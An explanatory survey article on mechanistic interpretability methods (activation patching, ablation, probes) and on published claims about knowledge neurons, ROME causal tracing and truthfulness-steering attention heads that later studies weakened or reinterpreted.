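# Mechanistic interpretability claims that were later weakened, revised or contradicted

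## What an interpretability claim says and how it is tested

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behavior by the computations inside it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program. Training sets a network's weights automatically, so nobody wrote down how the network arrives at an answer. Researchers run experiments on the network and propose an explanation, for example that a particular component looks up the city where a landmark stands. They have published many such explanations for language models, and later experiments have weakened, revised or contradicted some of the best known. Understanding how this can happen to careful work requires knowing what the standard experiments do to a network and how much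 each can establish.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a learned table (the embedding) turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then adds its output to the vector at each token position, and this running sum is called the residual stream. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage and colleagues point out that the architecture gives no single entry a special role, because rotating the stream together with every matrix that connects to it would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore often look for information along directions in the stream, or in subspaces (flat sets of several dimensions), rather than in single entries.

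Each block of the model has an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer. An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which work independently and move information between positions. At a given position, a head computes a weight for that position and each earlier one, applies a linear transformation to the stream at each of them, and adds the weighted sum to the stream at the given position. In "The Eiffel Tower is in", a head at the last word could bring over information that earlier layers had stored at "Tower".

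An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix, the up-projection, to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long. A nonlinear function then turns that list into the activations of the layer's neurons. A second matrix, the down-projection, shrinks the activations back to the size of the stream, and the layer adds the result to the stream. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) stress in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the neurons can affect the rest of the model only through the down-projection. Because that matrix maps many numbers to fewer, some changes to the neurons cancel out completely. Two prompts can therefore produce different neuron activations without the difference affecting the output.

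After the last block, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, which another function converts into probabilities for the next token. Researchers call any of these parts, from a whole layer down to a single neuron, a "component". They use "circuit" for a subset of components and connections that they believe produces a particular behaviour.

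### Activation patching

The basic experiment is activation patching, in which researchers run the model on one input, copy in an internal activation from another input, and see what changes. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it with two prompts and three runs.

1. In the clean run, the model gets "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves the activations of the components under study. The model's answer is "Paris".
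2. In the corrupted run, the model gets "The Colosseum is in". Its answer is "Rome".
3. In the patched run, the model gets "The Colosseum is in" again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the value from the clean run. Every later layer then computes from this mixed state.

If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component carries information that differs between the two prompts and affects later layers. Researchers usually repeat the third run for every head or layer and map the effects.

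To measure the movement, they mostly use the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Zhang and Nanda rescale it so that 0 means no better than the corrupted run and 1 means full recovery:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If, to use invented numbers, the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the effect is 6/8, or 0.75. The logit difference suits transformers because each component adds its output to the residual stream, and so adds a roughly fixed amount to the difference. Probabilities are less suitable. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

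They also describe a weakness of the logit difference. The corrupted run gives "Rome" a much higher logit than "Paris", so a patch that merely breaks the model and makes the two logits equal raises the difference from −4 to 0. In the invented example, that patch scores 0.5 even though it supplies no information about Paris.

Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. Both are English sentences about a landmark's location, so components that deal with English, or with the fact that the answer is a place, have similar values in both runs, and patching misses them. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a patch from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would instead find where the model represents the language of the prompt. A patch in a late layer can restore "Paris" even if the model retrieved the fact much earlier, because a component there has already received the output of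 everything before it.

Researchers vary this procedure. Causal tracing corrupts the prompt by adding random noise to the subject's tokens instead of naming another landmark, and subspace patching overwrites only part of a component's activation. Zhang and Nanda found that the corruption method and the metric can change which components appear important. Copying from the clean run into the corrupted one (denoising) tests whether a component is enough to restore the answer, while copying from the corrupted run into the clean one (noising) tests whether the model can do without it.

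### Ablation

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with another value, then measures the damage. Zero ablation uses zeros, and mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a set of prompts. Resample ablation uses the component's activation on another prompt and averages the damage over many such prompts.

Zero is an arbitrary replacement value, since a zero activation in a transformer doesn't inherently mean "no information". *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that mean and resample ablation remove only the information that varies across the chosen prompts. Whether this is desirable depends on the question being tested. For example, if every prompt asks for a city, these methods leave intact any part of the computation that makes the answer a city.

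Whether a test zeroes neurons or replaces their activations with values from other inputs can decide the result. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, ten two-option questions about capital cities and selected 12 neurons by how much damage zeroing them did. Zeroing all 12 cut the margin between the right and the wrong option by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect. Their activations hardly changed from question to question (a typical deviation of 0.12 against a typical size of 2.53). The model needed this nearly constant signal, but Yavuz found no sign that it carried information about the particular city. The experiment covered one small model and one narrow task, although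 the pattern held on ten further questions.

The inserted value can also do damage by itself. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate deletion, the loss of information that the component carried, from "spoofing", in which the new value gives later layers wrong information, for instance by making them process the prompt as a different one. To minimize spoofing, they used gradient descent to find the constant that does the least damage. On a sentence-completion task in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, that constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation for the median component, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. They argue that the extra damage from the standard methods is entirely spoofing. If so, spoofing accounted for most of the damage that each of those methods measured on this task.

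### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property of the input from the model's activations, such as whether the current word is a noun. High accuracy shows that a simple function can extract the information from the activations, but not that the model uses it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a linear probe on the final-layer residual stream to predict the right answer in trials where the model had given a wrong one. In one setting the probe reached an accuracy of 0.739, 37 times chance, so the right answer could often be read from the activations even though the model had not given it.

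A probe on an MLP layer's neurons can also accurately detect a difference between prompts that has no effect on the output, because the down-projection cancels it.

Probes can also succeed for the wrong reason. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) warns that a probe for grammatical category may instead be detecting which word is present, because the two are correlated. A large probe may also learn the task from its own training data, a concern that *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) traces to Hewitt and Liang (2019). Keeping the probe small guards against this, but if a small probe fails, the information may be either missing or present in a form the probe cannot extract.

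### Two redundant components

Removing a component tests whether it is necessary for a behaviour, meaning that the behaviour disappears without it. Putting in that component alone tests whether it is sufficient, meaning that the behaviour appears with it. A toy circuit that Heimersheim and Nanda use shows why these are separate questions.

Suppose that components A and B both feed a third component, C, which favours "Paris" if either of them signals the Eiffel Tower. The logit difference is 4 when C responds and 0 when it does not. (The numbers are invented.)

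| Experiment | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Clean prompt, no change | 4 |
| Clean prompt, ablate A | 4 |
| Clean prompt, ablate B | 4 |
| Clean prompt, ablate both | 0 |
| Corrupted prompt, no change | 0 |
| Corrupted prompt, patch in A from the clean run | 4 |
| Corrupted prompt, patch in B from the clean run | 4 |

If a signal from either A or B is enough for component C, ablating A or B alone has no effect, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that neither has a role. Patching A into the corrupted run recovers the whole effect, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that A is the mechanism. If C needs both signals, ablating either A or B destroys the behaviour, and patching in either one alone restores nothing.

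*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) connects this to an old puzzle in the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. A test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause, because the other rock still breaks the bottle. Testing every combination would solve the problem, but a model with a total of 234 attention heads and MLP layers has 2^234 combinations.

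It is less clear how often real models behave like this. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated exact, simultaneous redundancy in a large language model, and that the effects of components more often add up, so each component's effect remains visible. However, researchers had found backup heads, which contribute little until an experimenter ablates another head and then take over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. Ablation would then show only about 30% of the original component's contribution.

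### Four things a claim may assert

The sentence "head H retrieves the landmark's city" may imply that H matters for the answer, that H's role is to retrieve the city, that no other component does this, and that all of this holds for other inputs and other models. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Ablation tests whether a component matters, but it may not show what the component does. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits of heads and MLP layers for six tasks in five models, then zeroed each circuit. On most tasks, this reduced accuracy more than zeroing a random set of components of the same size and make-up. But zeroing a different task's circuit reduced accuracy nearly as much. Removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, or 5.4 points more with a different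 method of picking circuits. Most of the components shared between tasks' circuits were MLP layers that the models seem to need for everything. Zeroing circuits of individual neurons reduced accuracy much more on their own task than on others, but the neurons that recurred across a task's examples made up only about 4% of the circuit for any one example.

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) argues that showing what a component does requires a control for the specific content it carries, because a control for whether anything changed is too weak. If H carries the landmark's city, then patching H from a prompt about Big Ben should change the answer to "London", and patching it from a prompt about the Louvre should change it to "Paris". A general loss of confidence would not support the claim.

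A component can pass that kind of test without being the only one that would. Yavuz also used questions that take two steps, such as one leading from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Copying 12 neurons' activations from the first-step question (who is the main character?) into the two-step question made the model prefer the intermediate answer, Simba, to the correct one, Scar. The same thing happened in 28 of 32 such cases across three small models, and never with 12 random neurons. Yet in 17 of those 28 cases, the group of 12 contained two subsets with no neuron in common, each of which was enough on its own. He identified these subsets from the logits and did not check them in generated text. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the general point that patching identifies one sufficient way to control the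 behaviour, and that a claim to have found *the* mechanism also has to rule out the alternatives. A high faithfulness score, which measures how closely a circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour, does not rule them out either.

Even a unique explanation for one set of prompts in one model would not show what happens on other prompts or in other models. Yavuz's two-step groups kept their effect when he rephrased the question but had much weaker effects on other questions. On the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the preferred answer had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. Heimersheim and Nanda say that activation patching supports no claims about behaviour outside the tested prompts.

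Evidence that an effect carries over to new questions does not fill the earlier gaps. The 12 neurons from the capital-city experiment lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions, nearly as much as on the original ten, but there was still no evidence that they held information about the city in question.

### Words for the outcome

Later work can affect a published claim in several ways, which the word "debunked" does not distinguish. The four words below apply to a paper's central claim as the paper first stated it, including any hedges.

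- Contradicted: a later test found the central claim false.
- Narrowed: the claim holds, but for fewer models, inputs or tasks than the paper first said.
- Reinterpreted: the observation stands, but its explanation has changed.
- Disputed: informed researchers still disagree about whether the claim failed.

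## Facts stored in particular layers, and editing that works elsewhere

A language model can correctly complete "The capital of Ireland is", and researchers have tried to find which part of the network stores such facts. Most of the best-known answers point to the MLP layers. In 2021 Geva and colleagues proposed that an MLP layer works like a lookup table. Each neuron responds to a pattern in the input (the key) and adds the matching column of the down-projection to the residual stream (the value). If facts are stored this way, a researcher should be able to find the entry for a fact and rewrite it. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) claimed to find the entry in a few neurons, and *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) claimed to find it in a range of middle layers.

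### Knowledge neurons

Dai and colleagues worked with BERT, a Google model from 2018 that fills in blanks in text. They used 27,738 facts, each a triple such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin), and turned each fact into about nine differently worded prompts with the answer left blank. For each prompt they scored the MLP neurons at the position of the blank:

$$\text{Attr}(w) = \bar{w}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

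Here $\bar{w}$ is the neuron's actual activation and $P$ is the probability of the right answer at a given activation. The score adds up the changes in $P$ as the neuron goes from zero to $\bar{w}$. For each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored above 20% of the highest score. They then kept only the neurons shared by most prompts for the same fact, reasoning that neurons for grammar or particular words would vary with the wording.

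This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, out of 36,864 in the model. The number is small partly because Dai and colleagues adjusted the sharing threshold until the average fell between two and five. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. Changing neurons chosen only for their high activation had almost no effect. Two facts with different relations shared only 0.09 neurons on average. Dai and colleagues called these studies preliminary and the storage of facts in MLP layers a hypothesis.

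The suppression test is weaker than it looks because it largely repeats the criterion used to select the neurons. Taken as written, the integral above equals $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$, the drop in probability from zeroing that one neuron. The previous section described neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that also passed a zeroing test but carried a nearly constant signal, with no sign of information about the particular city. Dai and colleagues have evidence against that possibility here. On text from the web, the selected neurons were much more active where both the subject and the answer appeared (0.485 on average) than where only the subject did (0.019). They did not test whether the same procedure would find equally neat neurons for something other than a fact.

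*What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) ran that test by applying the procedure to the grammatical rule that "this" and "that" go with singular nouns and "these" and "those" with plural ones. Using 1,000 sentence pairs and BERT, it found one neuron shared by both singular words and another shared by both plural words. Suppressing these neurons changed the probabilities of words that mark number. The procedure located a grammatical rule about as sharply as it had located facts.

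They also found that changing the activations of knowledge neurons mostly shifted probabilities and had only a limited effect on which answer the model ranked first. This is compatible with the original 29% drop, because a right answer that falls from a probability of 0.9 to 0.64 is still the top answer. Meng and colleagues had used a version of knowledge-neuron editing to try to make GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, state falsehoods. The false answer was more probable than the true one in 28.7% of cases, against 22.2% with no edit.

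Niu and colleagues then proposed two criteria for edits, beyond surviving rewording. A model edited to say that Rome is the capital of Canada should also say that the capital of Canada is Rome, and one edited to say that dentists treat toothaches should also say that they treat tooth pain. Niu and colleagues report that existing editing methods did badly on both criteria, and conclude that MLP weights store "token expression patterns" that do not amount to knowledge.

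How serious the symmetry failure is depends on what counts as knowledge, since a model might store a statement and its reverse separately. Meng and colleagues had already said that their own edits work in only one direction, so changing both statements takes two edits. The grammar result is harder to answer because it shows that the method does not separate facts from other regularities in text. The outcome for knowledge neurons is *reinterpreted*. Small groups of neurons do shift the probability of particular answers, but this is no longer good evidence that they store the facts.

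### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues used a different method, causal tracing, to look for where facts are stored. It is activation patching with random noise as the corruption. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model predicts "Seattle". The researcher adds noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"), and the model usually stops predicting "Seattle". The noise is three times as large as the standard deviation of the embeddings. The researcher then restores the clean activation at one token and one layer while the subject stays noisy.

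The effect of an activation $h$ is the probability of the right answer $o$ that it brings back:

$$\text{IE}(h) = P_{\text{restored}(h)}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

They averaged this over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 points. To separate MLP from attention, they restored the outputs of each separately, ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, MLP outputs brought back up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6. Late layers at the last token of the prompt also had large effects, mostly through attention, which is unsurprising because the model is about to answer there.

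A further experiment tested whether the MLP layers are needed at the subject token. It restored the clean state at one layer while holding the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Restoring the state in the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring it in higher layers worked almost as well as before. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead produced no such pattern. The MLP layers in between therefore seem to compute something from the subject that the answer depends on.

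Based on these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the network receive a representation of the subject and output properties of it, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well.

### From restoring a layer to editing it

Tracing changes activations, while the claim concerns weights. To connect the two, Meng and colleagues built an editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats the down-projection matrix $W$ of one MLP layer as a memory that turns a key vector $k$ into a value vector $v = Wk$. The key $k_*$ for a subject is the layer's neuron activations at the subject's last token, averaged over texts that put different random words before it. Gradient descent finds the new value $v_*$, which is the layer output that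 makes the model give the desired false answer without changing much else about the subject. The edit then replaces $W$ with

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

where $C$ describes how keys vary, as estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ cancels the fraction and gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the same change applies in proportion to $(C^{-1}k_*)^T k$, which is small if $k$ has little in common with $k_*$. The added matrix is a column vector times a row vector, hence "rank-one".

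They tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 false statements, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. After practically every edit, GPT-2 XL rated the false answer as more likely than the true one, and it did so on 96.4% of reworded prompts. It still preferred the right answer for similar subjects 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning inserted the falsehoods just as reliably, but the model then preferred the right answer for similar subjects only 40.4% of the time.

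ROME was therefore a good editor for its time, but Meng and colleagues also used it as evidence about where facts are stored. They edited at many combinations of layer and token and averaged the results. Edits worked best at the subject's last token, and they carried over to reworded prompts best around layer 18, inside the range found by tracing. They concluded that they accurately understood where and how the model stores facts. MEMIT, a later method from the same group, also relies on tracing to choose layers, but spreads the change over several neighbouring MLP layers so that it can edit many facts at once.

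### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

Tracing and editing agreed on average, which can happen even when they disagree on individual facts. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing effect, fact 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Tracing effect, fact 2 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Average tracing effect | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Edit success, either fact | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

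Averaged across facts, tracing effects and edit success both peak in the middle layer. But tracing locates fact 1 in an early layer and fact 2 in a late one, and neither fact is easiest to edit in the layer where tracing locates it.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues compared the layers where causal tracing located facts with the layers where editing worked. They used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and 652 CounterFact facts that it completed correctly. ROME and MEMIT edit layers 4 to 9 in this model. For many of the facts, tracing peaked outside that range, at layers such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but the editing methods still worked well.

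For each fact and layer they computed two numbers. The tracing effect was the fraction of the lost probability that came back when they restored five neighbouring MLP layers, taking whichever token gave the largest effect. The rewrite score measured the success of an edit as the gain in the false answer's probability, divided by the largest gain possible:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}}{1 - P_{\text{before}}}$$

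At layer 6, facts with a stronger tracing effect had slightly lower rewrite scores (a correlation of −0.13), although they should have had higher ones if facts are easiest to rewrite where the model stores them. The correlation was close to zero at most other layers. The choice of which layer to edit predicted almost all of the variation in rewrite scores, with an $R^2$ of 0.947 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The tracing effect alone gave an $R^2$ of 0.016, and the two together gave 0.948.

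The mismatch may arise because tracing concerns a true fact the model already stores, whereas ROME inserts a false one. So they designed four other editing problems that resemble tracing more closely, and tried four methods on each: ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning one layer, and fine-tuning five neighbouring layers.

| Editing problem | What the edit has to do | Largest gain in $R^2$ from adding tracing |
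|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original) | Produce a chosen false answer | 0.002 |
| Tracing reversal | Produce the answer the model gives when the subject is noisy | 0.015 |
| Fact erasure | Make the true answer less likely | 0.003 |
| Fact amplification | Make the true answer more likely | 0.011 |
| Fact forcing | Produce the true answer although the subject is noisy | 0.032 |

Tracing helped most with fact forcing, which uses the same noisy input as tracing. Hase and colleagues say fact forcing has little practical use, and even for this task, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the trace. In case the other facts were spread too widely across layers, they also examined the 74 facts whose tracing effect was concentrated in a few layers, and found nearly the same result (0.927 for the layer alone, 0.929 with tracing).

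### Whether a ceiling produced the result

ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. When nearly every edit succeeds, there is almost no variation in success for tracing to predict, so the correlation would be near zero even if it mattered where a fact was stored. The scores were high partly because Hase and colleagues tuned each method towards a high rewrite score, capped at 99%.

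The ceiling also affects how to read the 0.947. The reported prediction errors imply that the average score at layer 28, the last layer, was close to zero. The edited layer predicts success so well mainly because edits fail at layer 28 and succeed at the earlier layers, so the 0.947 is weak evidence about which earlier layer is best. Neither of the paper's most quotable figures, the −0.13 and the 0.947, would be convincing alone.

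The other measurements leave room for differences between facts. Hase and colleagues also scored edits on reworded prompts, which put unrelated text before the subject. For ROME, the edited layer alone gave an $R^2$ of only 0.279, so scores must have varied a lot among facts edited at the same layer. Adding tracing results raised the $R^2$ to 0.303. For MEMIT, adding them raised it from 0.246 to 0.269. On a score that combined rewriting, rewording and the effect on similar subjects, the relation between tracing and ROME's success was somewhat negative at most layers. Variants of the editing task gave similar results. In fact forcing with MEMIT, for example, the layer explained only about a third of the variation in rewrite scores, and tracing added less than one percentage point.

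They got similar results with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset of questions, and when they located facts by zeroing activations instead of restoring them. A ceiling effect cannot explain all of these results. The tracing effect for a single fact may still be a noisy measurement, which would weaken any correlation with editing even if the average over many facts were meaningful. The experiments also cover only short English prompts and two models, neither larger than 6 billion parameters.

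### What tracing and editing each measure

Hase and colleagues interpret causal tracing as showing where information about a fact is present as the model processes a prompt, and editing as showing where changing the weights can alter the answer. These places need not be the same, so the researchers do not conclude that causal tracing is wrong. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that builds up over five or ten other layers. Many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to.

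They did not test this hypothesis, and they noted a difficulty with it. Later layers depend on suitable input from earlier ones, so it should matter where information enters the residual stream. Another explanation, covered in the section on subspace patching, is that such edits activate a normally dormant pathway.

Hase and colleagues thank Meng and Bau in their paper for discussing its methods and conclusions. A conjecture in the original ROME paper could partly answer their findings. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any middle layer could store a fact equally well, which would explain why edits succeed at many layers. But if that is true, a successful edit at a middle layer shows that the layer can hold a fact and gives no evidence that it held the original one. The conjecture also covers only middle layers, while ROME's rewrite scores in GPT-J were above 96% even at layers 1 and 25.

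The same problem affects other work that tests a claimed location by changing the model there, including the knowledge-neuron experiments. A successful intervention is evidence for the claimed location only if interventions elsewhere work less well. The next section describes later studies that use random locations as a comparison for this reason.

Hase and colleagues still accept that tracing helped reveal the role of early-to-middle MLP layers at the subject's last token, and that ROME does better on average when it edits at that token than at others. They add that a fact-by-fact comparison would be better evidence for the choice of token too.

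### Retests in 2026

Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), who built a graphical tool for exploring edits, found some support for the possibility that tracing is noisy for single facts. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, they traced the same fact in GPT-2 XL with different wordings. For the Eiffel Tower and Paris, the peak was at layer 16 with "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 with a third wording. For the Space Needle's location, the peak moved between layers 18 and 14. Where a fact is stored should not depend on how the prompt is worded, so at least some of this movement comes from how the model processes the prompt.

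This demonstration used only a handful of prompts. Benz and colleagues say that the variation needs deeper study, and that the results tended to converge on a similar region of the model. Tracing may therefore be stable enough to identify a region but not a single layer, which is a problem particularly for ROME because it edits exactly one layer.

They also looked at what an edit does inside the model. Without an edit, GPT-2 XL completes "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa". When they read off the most likely next tokens from the residual stream after each layer, the first sign of South Africa in the top ten was at layer 39. After a ROME edit to "Germany" at layer 17, "Germany" was the top token at layer 24. If the edit had rewritten the stored birthplace, one would expect the new answer to emerge at about the same depth as the old one. This is one example, but it fits the idea that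 edits override a fact instead of replacing it.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tested whether the location carries over to masked diffusion models. These models start from an answer made up entirely of blanks and fill them in over several steps, using the text on both sides of each blank. In two such models, LLaDA and Dream, causal tracing again pointed to early-to-middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject, but the effects were weaker and more spread out than in comparable ordinary models. Zeroing MLP outputs and a gradient-based method gave nearly the same ranking of layers as tracing.

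They then edited four neighbouring layers at a time, moved this window through the network, and compared edit success with tracing. The rank correlation, which measures how similarly two methods order the layers, was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream. In Dream, edits kept working well in layers where the tracing effect had declined. Park and Jo therefore chose the layers to edit by measuring edit success directly. In a smaller diffusion model, DiffuGPT-m, tracing peaked at the first token of the subject, while edits worked best at the last token.

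The 0.98 is not evidence against Hase and colleagues. Park and Jo traced one set of facts and edited another, so they could compare only the average curves, as Meng and colleagues had done. Their result shows that even these averages can disagree, and that nobody can tell in advance whether they will in a given model.

The ROME paper's claim has been *reinterpreted*. Early-to-middle MLP layers at the end of the subject do contribute to recalling facts, and edits there do change the model's answers. But the success of those edits no longer confirms that the model stored the fact in the edited layer. The original test of whether tracing and editing agreed could not have revealed this, because it averaged over facts first.

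## Claims to have located truthfulness inside a model

When researchers asked LLaMA-7B, an open language model, what happens if you smash a mirror, it answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Models repeat misconceptions like this even when a probe can tell true answers from false ones using their activations. If researchers could find how a model represents truth, they might be able to steer it towards true answers, or notice when its output conflicts with that representation. Two influential papers proposed ways to do this. Later researchers tested one proposal by making edits at random places, a comparison missing from the work on editing facts, and the other by checking whether properties besides truth meet its criterion.

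### Shifting a few attention heads

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) looked for truthfulness in the 1,024 attention heads of LLaMA-7B (32 in each of 32 layers). They used TruthfulQA, which has several true and false answers to each of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions.

1. Run the model on each question together with one of its answers, and save the output of every head at the last token.
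2. For each head, train a linear probe to tell true answers from false ones, and rank the heads by the probe's accuracy on answers left out of the training. The best head reached 83.3%, while many were no better than chance.
3. For each of the top-ranked heads, subtract the average output on false answers from the average output on true ones. This gives a direction $\theta_h$ for head $h$.
4. While the model writes an answer, change the head's output $o_h$ at every token to $o_h + \alpha\sigma_h\theta_h$. Here $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along $\theta_h$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength.

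They chose 48 heads and a strength of 15 after trying a range of values. A model can be truthful by always replying "I have no comment", so their main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. The shift raised this score from 30.5% to 43.5% in LLaMA-7B, and from 32.5% to 65.1% in Alpaca, a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. With the shift, the model answered the mirror question by saying that the pieces will break. In LLaMA-7B, putting example questions and answers in the prompt scored higher than the shift (49.5%), and combining the two scored slightly higher still (51.4%).

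Li and colleagues concluded that a subset of attention heads seemed to play an outsized role in truthfulness, but did not claim to understand what the shift does inside the model. Their controls support the choice of direction. In a separate comparison, the mean-difference shift scored 42.3%, while a random direction at the same heads scored 31.2%, barely above the unedited model. Shifting all 1,024 heads scored only 35.4%. Neither control compares the chosen heads with an equally small set of other heads.

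### Better edits at random heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, compared 16 heads chosen with probes in Alpaca-7B against 16 random sets of 16 heads, calculating the shifts in the same way for each set. Shifting the chosen heads produced much higher scores (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). Shifting random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

Wang and Veitch noticed that the choice of heads and the shift depend on the same statistics, so the result is weaker evidence than it looks that the chosen heads are special. If a probe cannot separate true from false answers at some head, the difference between their averages there may be mostly noise, and adding it won't help. The experiment therefore compared a good edit at the chosen heads with a poor edit at the random ones. A fair test would use the best possible edit at each location.

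They looked for that edit by training. For each question they paired a true answer with a false one, and used a method for aligning models with human preferences to make the true answer more likely relative to the false one, up to a set limit. Training changed only the matrix $W$ in each layer that carries the heads' outputs into the residual stream. The change adds this vector to the layer's output:

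$$\langle a, o\rangle \sum_h W_h b_h$$

Here $o$ contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, and $W_h$ is the part of the matrix that belongs to head $h$. The learned parameters are $a$, which determines the strength of the edit, and $b_h$, the vector added at head $h$. Fixing $b_h$ at zero for all but selected heads confines the edit to those heads.

When training could edit every head, the model achieved a nearly perfect balance of truthful and informative answers, far better than with the original shift. Wang and Veitch call this tuning the full model, although it changes only the attention output matrices, and those only in a restricted way. Edits at the 16 chosen heads did about as well, as did many of the edits at the same random sets of heads that had seemed useless before. The earlier gap between the chosen and random heads came mainly from the quality of the edits.

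Editing sixteen heads might give training enough freedom to produce any behaviour, so the researchers trained a separate edit at each of 24 randomly chosen heads. Five of these edits worked as well as tuning all heads, and none of those five heads had high probe accuracy. As with the edits to facts, a successful edit was not evidence of a unique location, because edits at several locations succeeded.

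The single-head edit can use information from the whole layer. In the formula above, its strength $\langle a, o\rangle$ depends on all 32 heads, and only the added vector is confined to one head. This helps explain why editing an unremarkable head is enough, so the result doesn't imply that the head stores truthfulness. The experiments also cover only one model and one dataset, and fine-tuned language models judged the answers.

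### What remains special about the probed heads

Wang and Veitch found that the probed heads kept a small advantage on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which measures which of several fixed answers the model rates as most likely. The model might never write any of those answers itself, so the heads may matter more for how it ranks given answers than for what it writes. Wang and Veitch caution that their results are not rigorous evidence even for that.

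Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024) had already made a useful comparison in *LoFiT*. They trained a fixed vector for each selected head, so their edits could not use information from other heads in the layer. The table gives multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA in percent.

| Model (heads edited) | No edit | Original shift, probed heads | Trained edit, random heads | Trained edit, probed heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
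| Gemma-7B (16) | 31.5 | 29.7 | 55.2 | 56.7 |
| Llama 2-7B (32) | 28.4 | 33.4 | 46.6 | 57.1 |
| Llama 2-13B (48) | 29.1 | 32.7 | 54.3 | 56.5 |

Trained edits at random heads beat the original shift at probed heads by at least 13 points. Probed heads clearly beat random ones only in Llama 2-7B. In the other two models the gap was about two points or less, and Yin and colleagues averaged their main results over only two runs. On a task about family relations, random heads did slightly better than probed heads in all three models. Still, they found that other ways of choosing heads beat random choice on average, so location does affect how well training works.

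Researchers still use the original method, which *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) describes as a way to identify and modify specific attention heads. However, *REAL* (2025), which chooses heads differently, reports that the original method failed on Qwen and Llama-3.1 models, probably because their heads share some of their computations.

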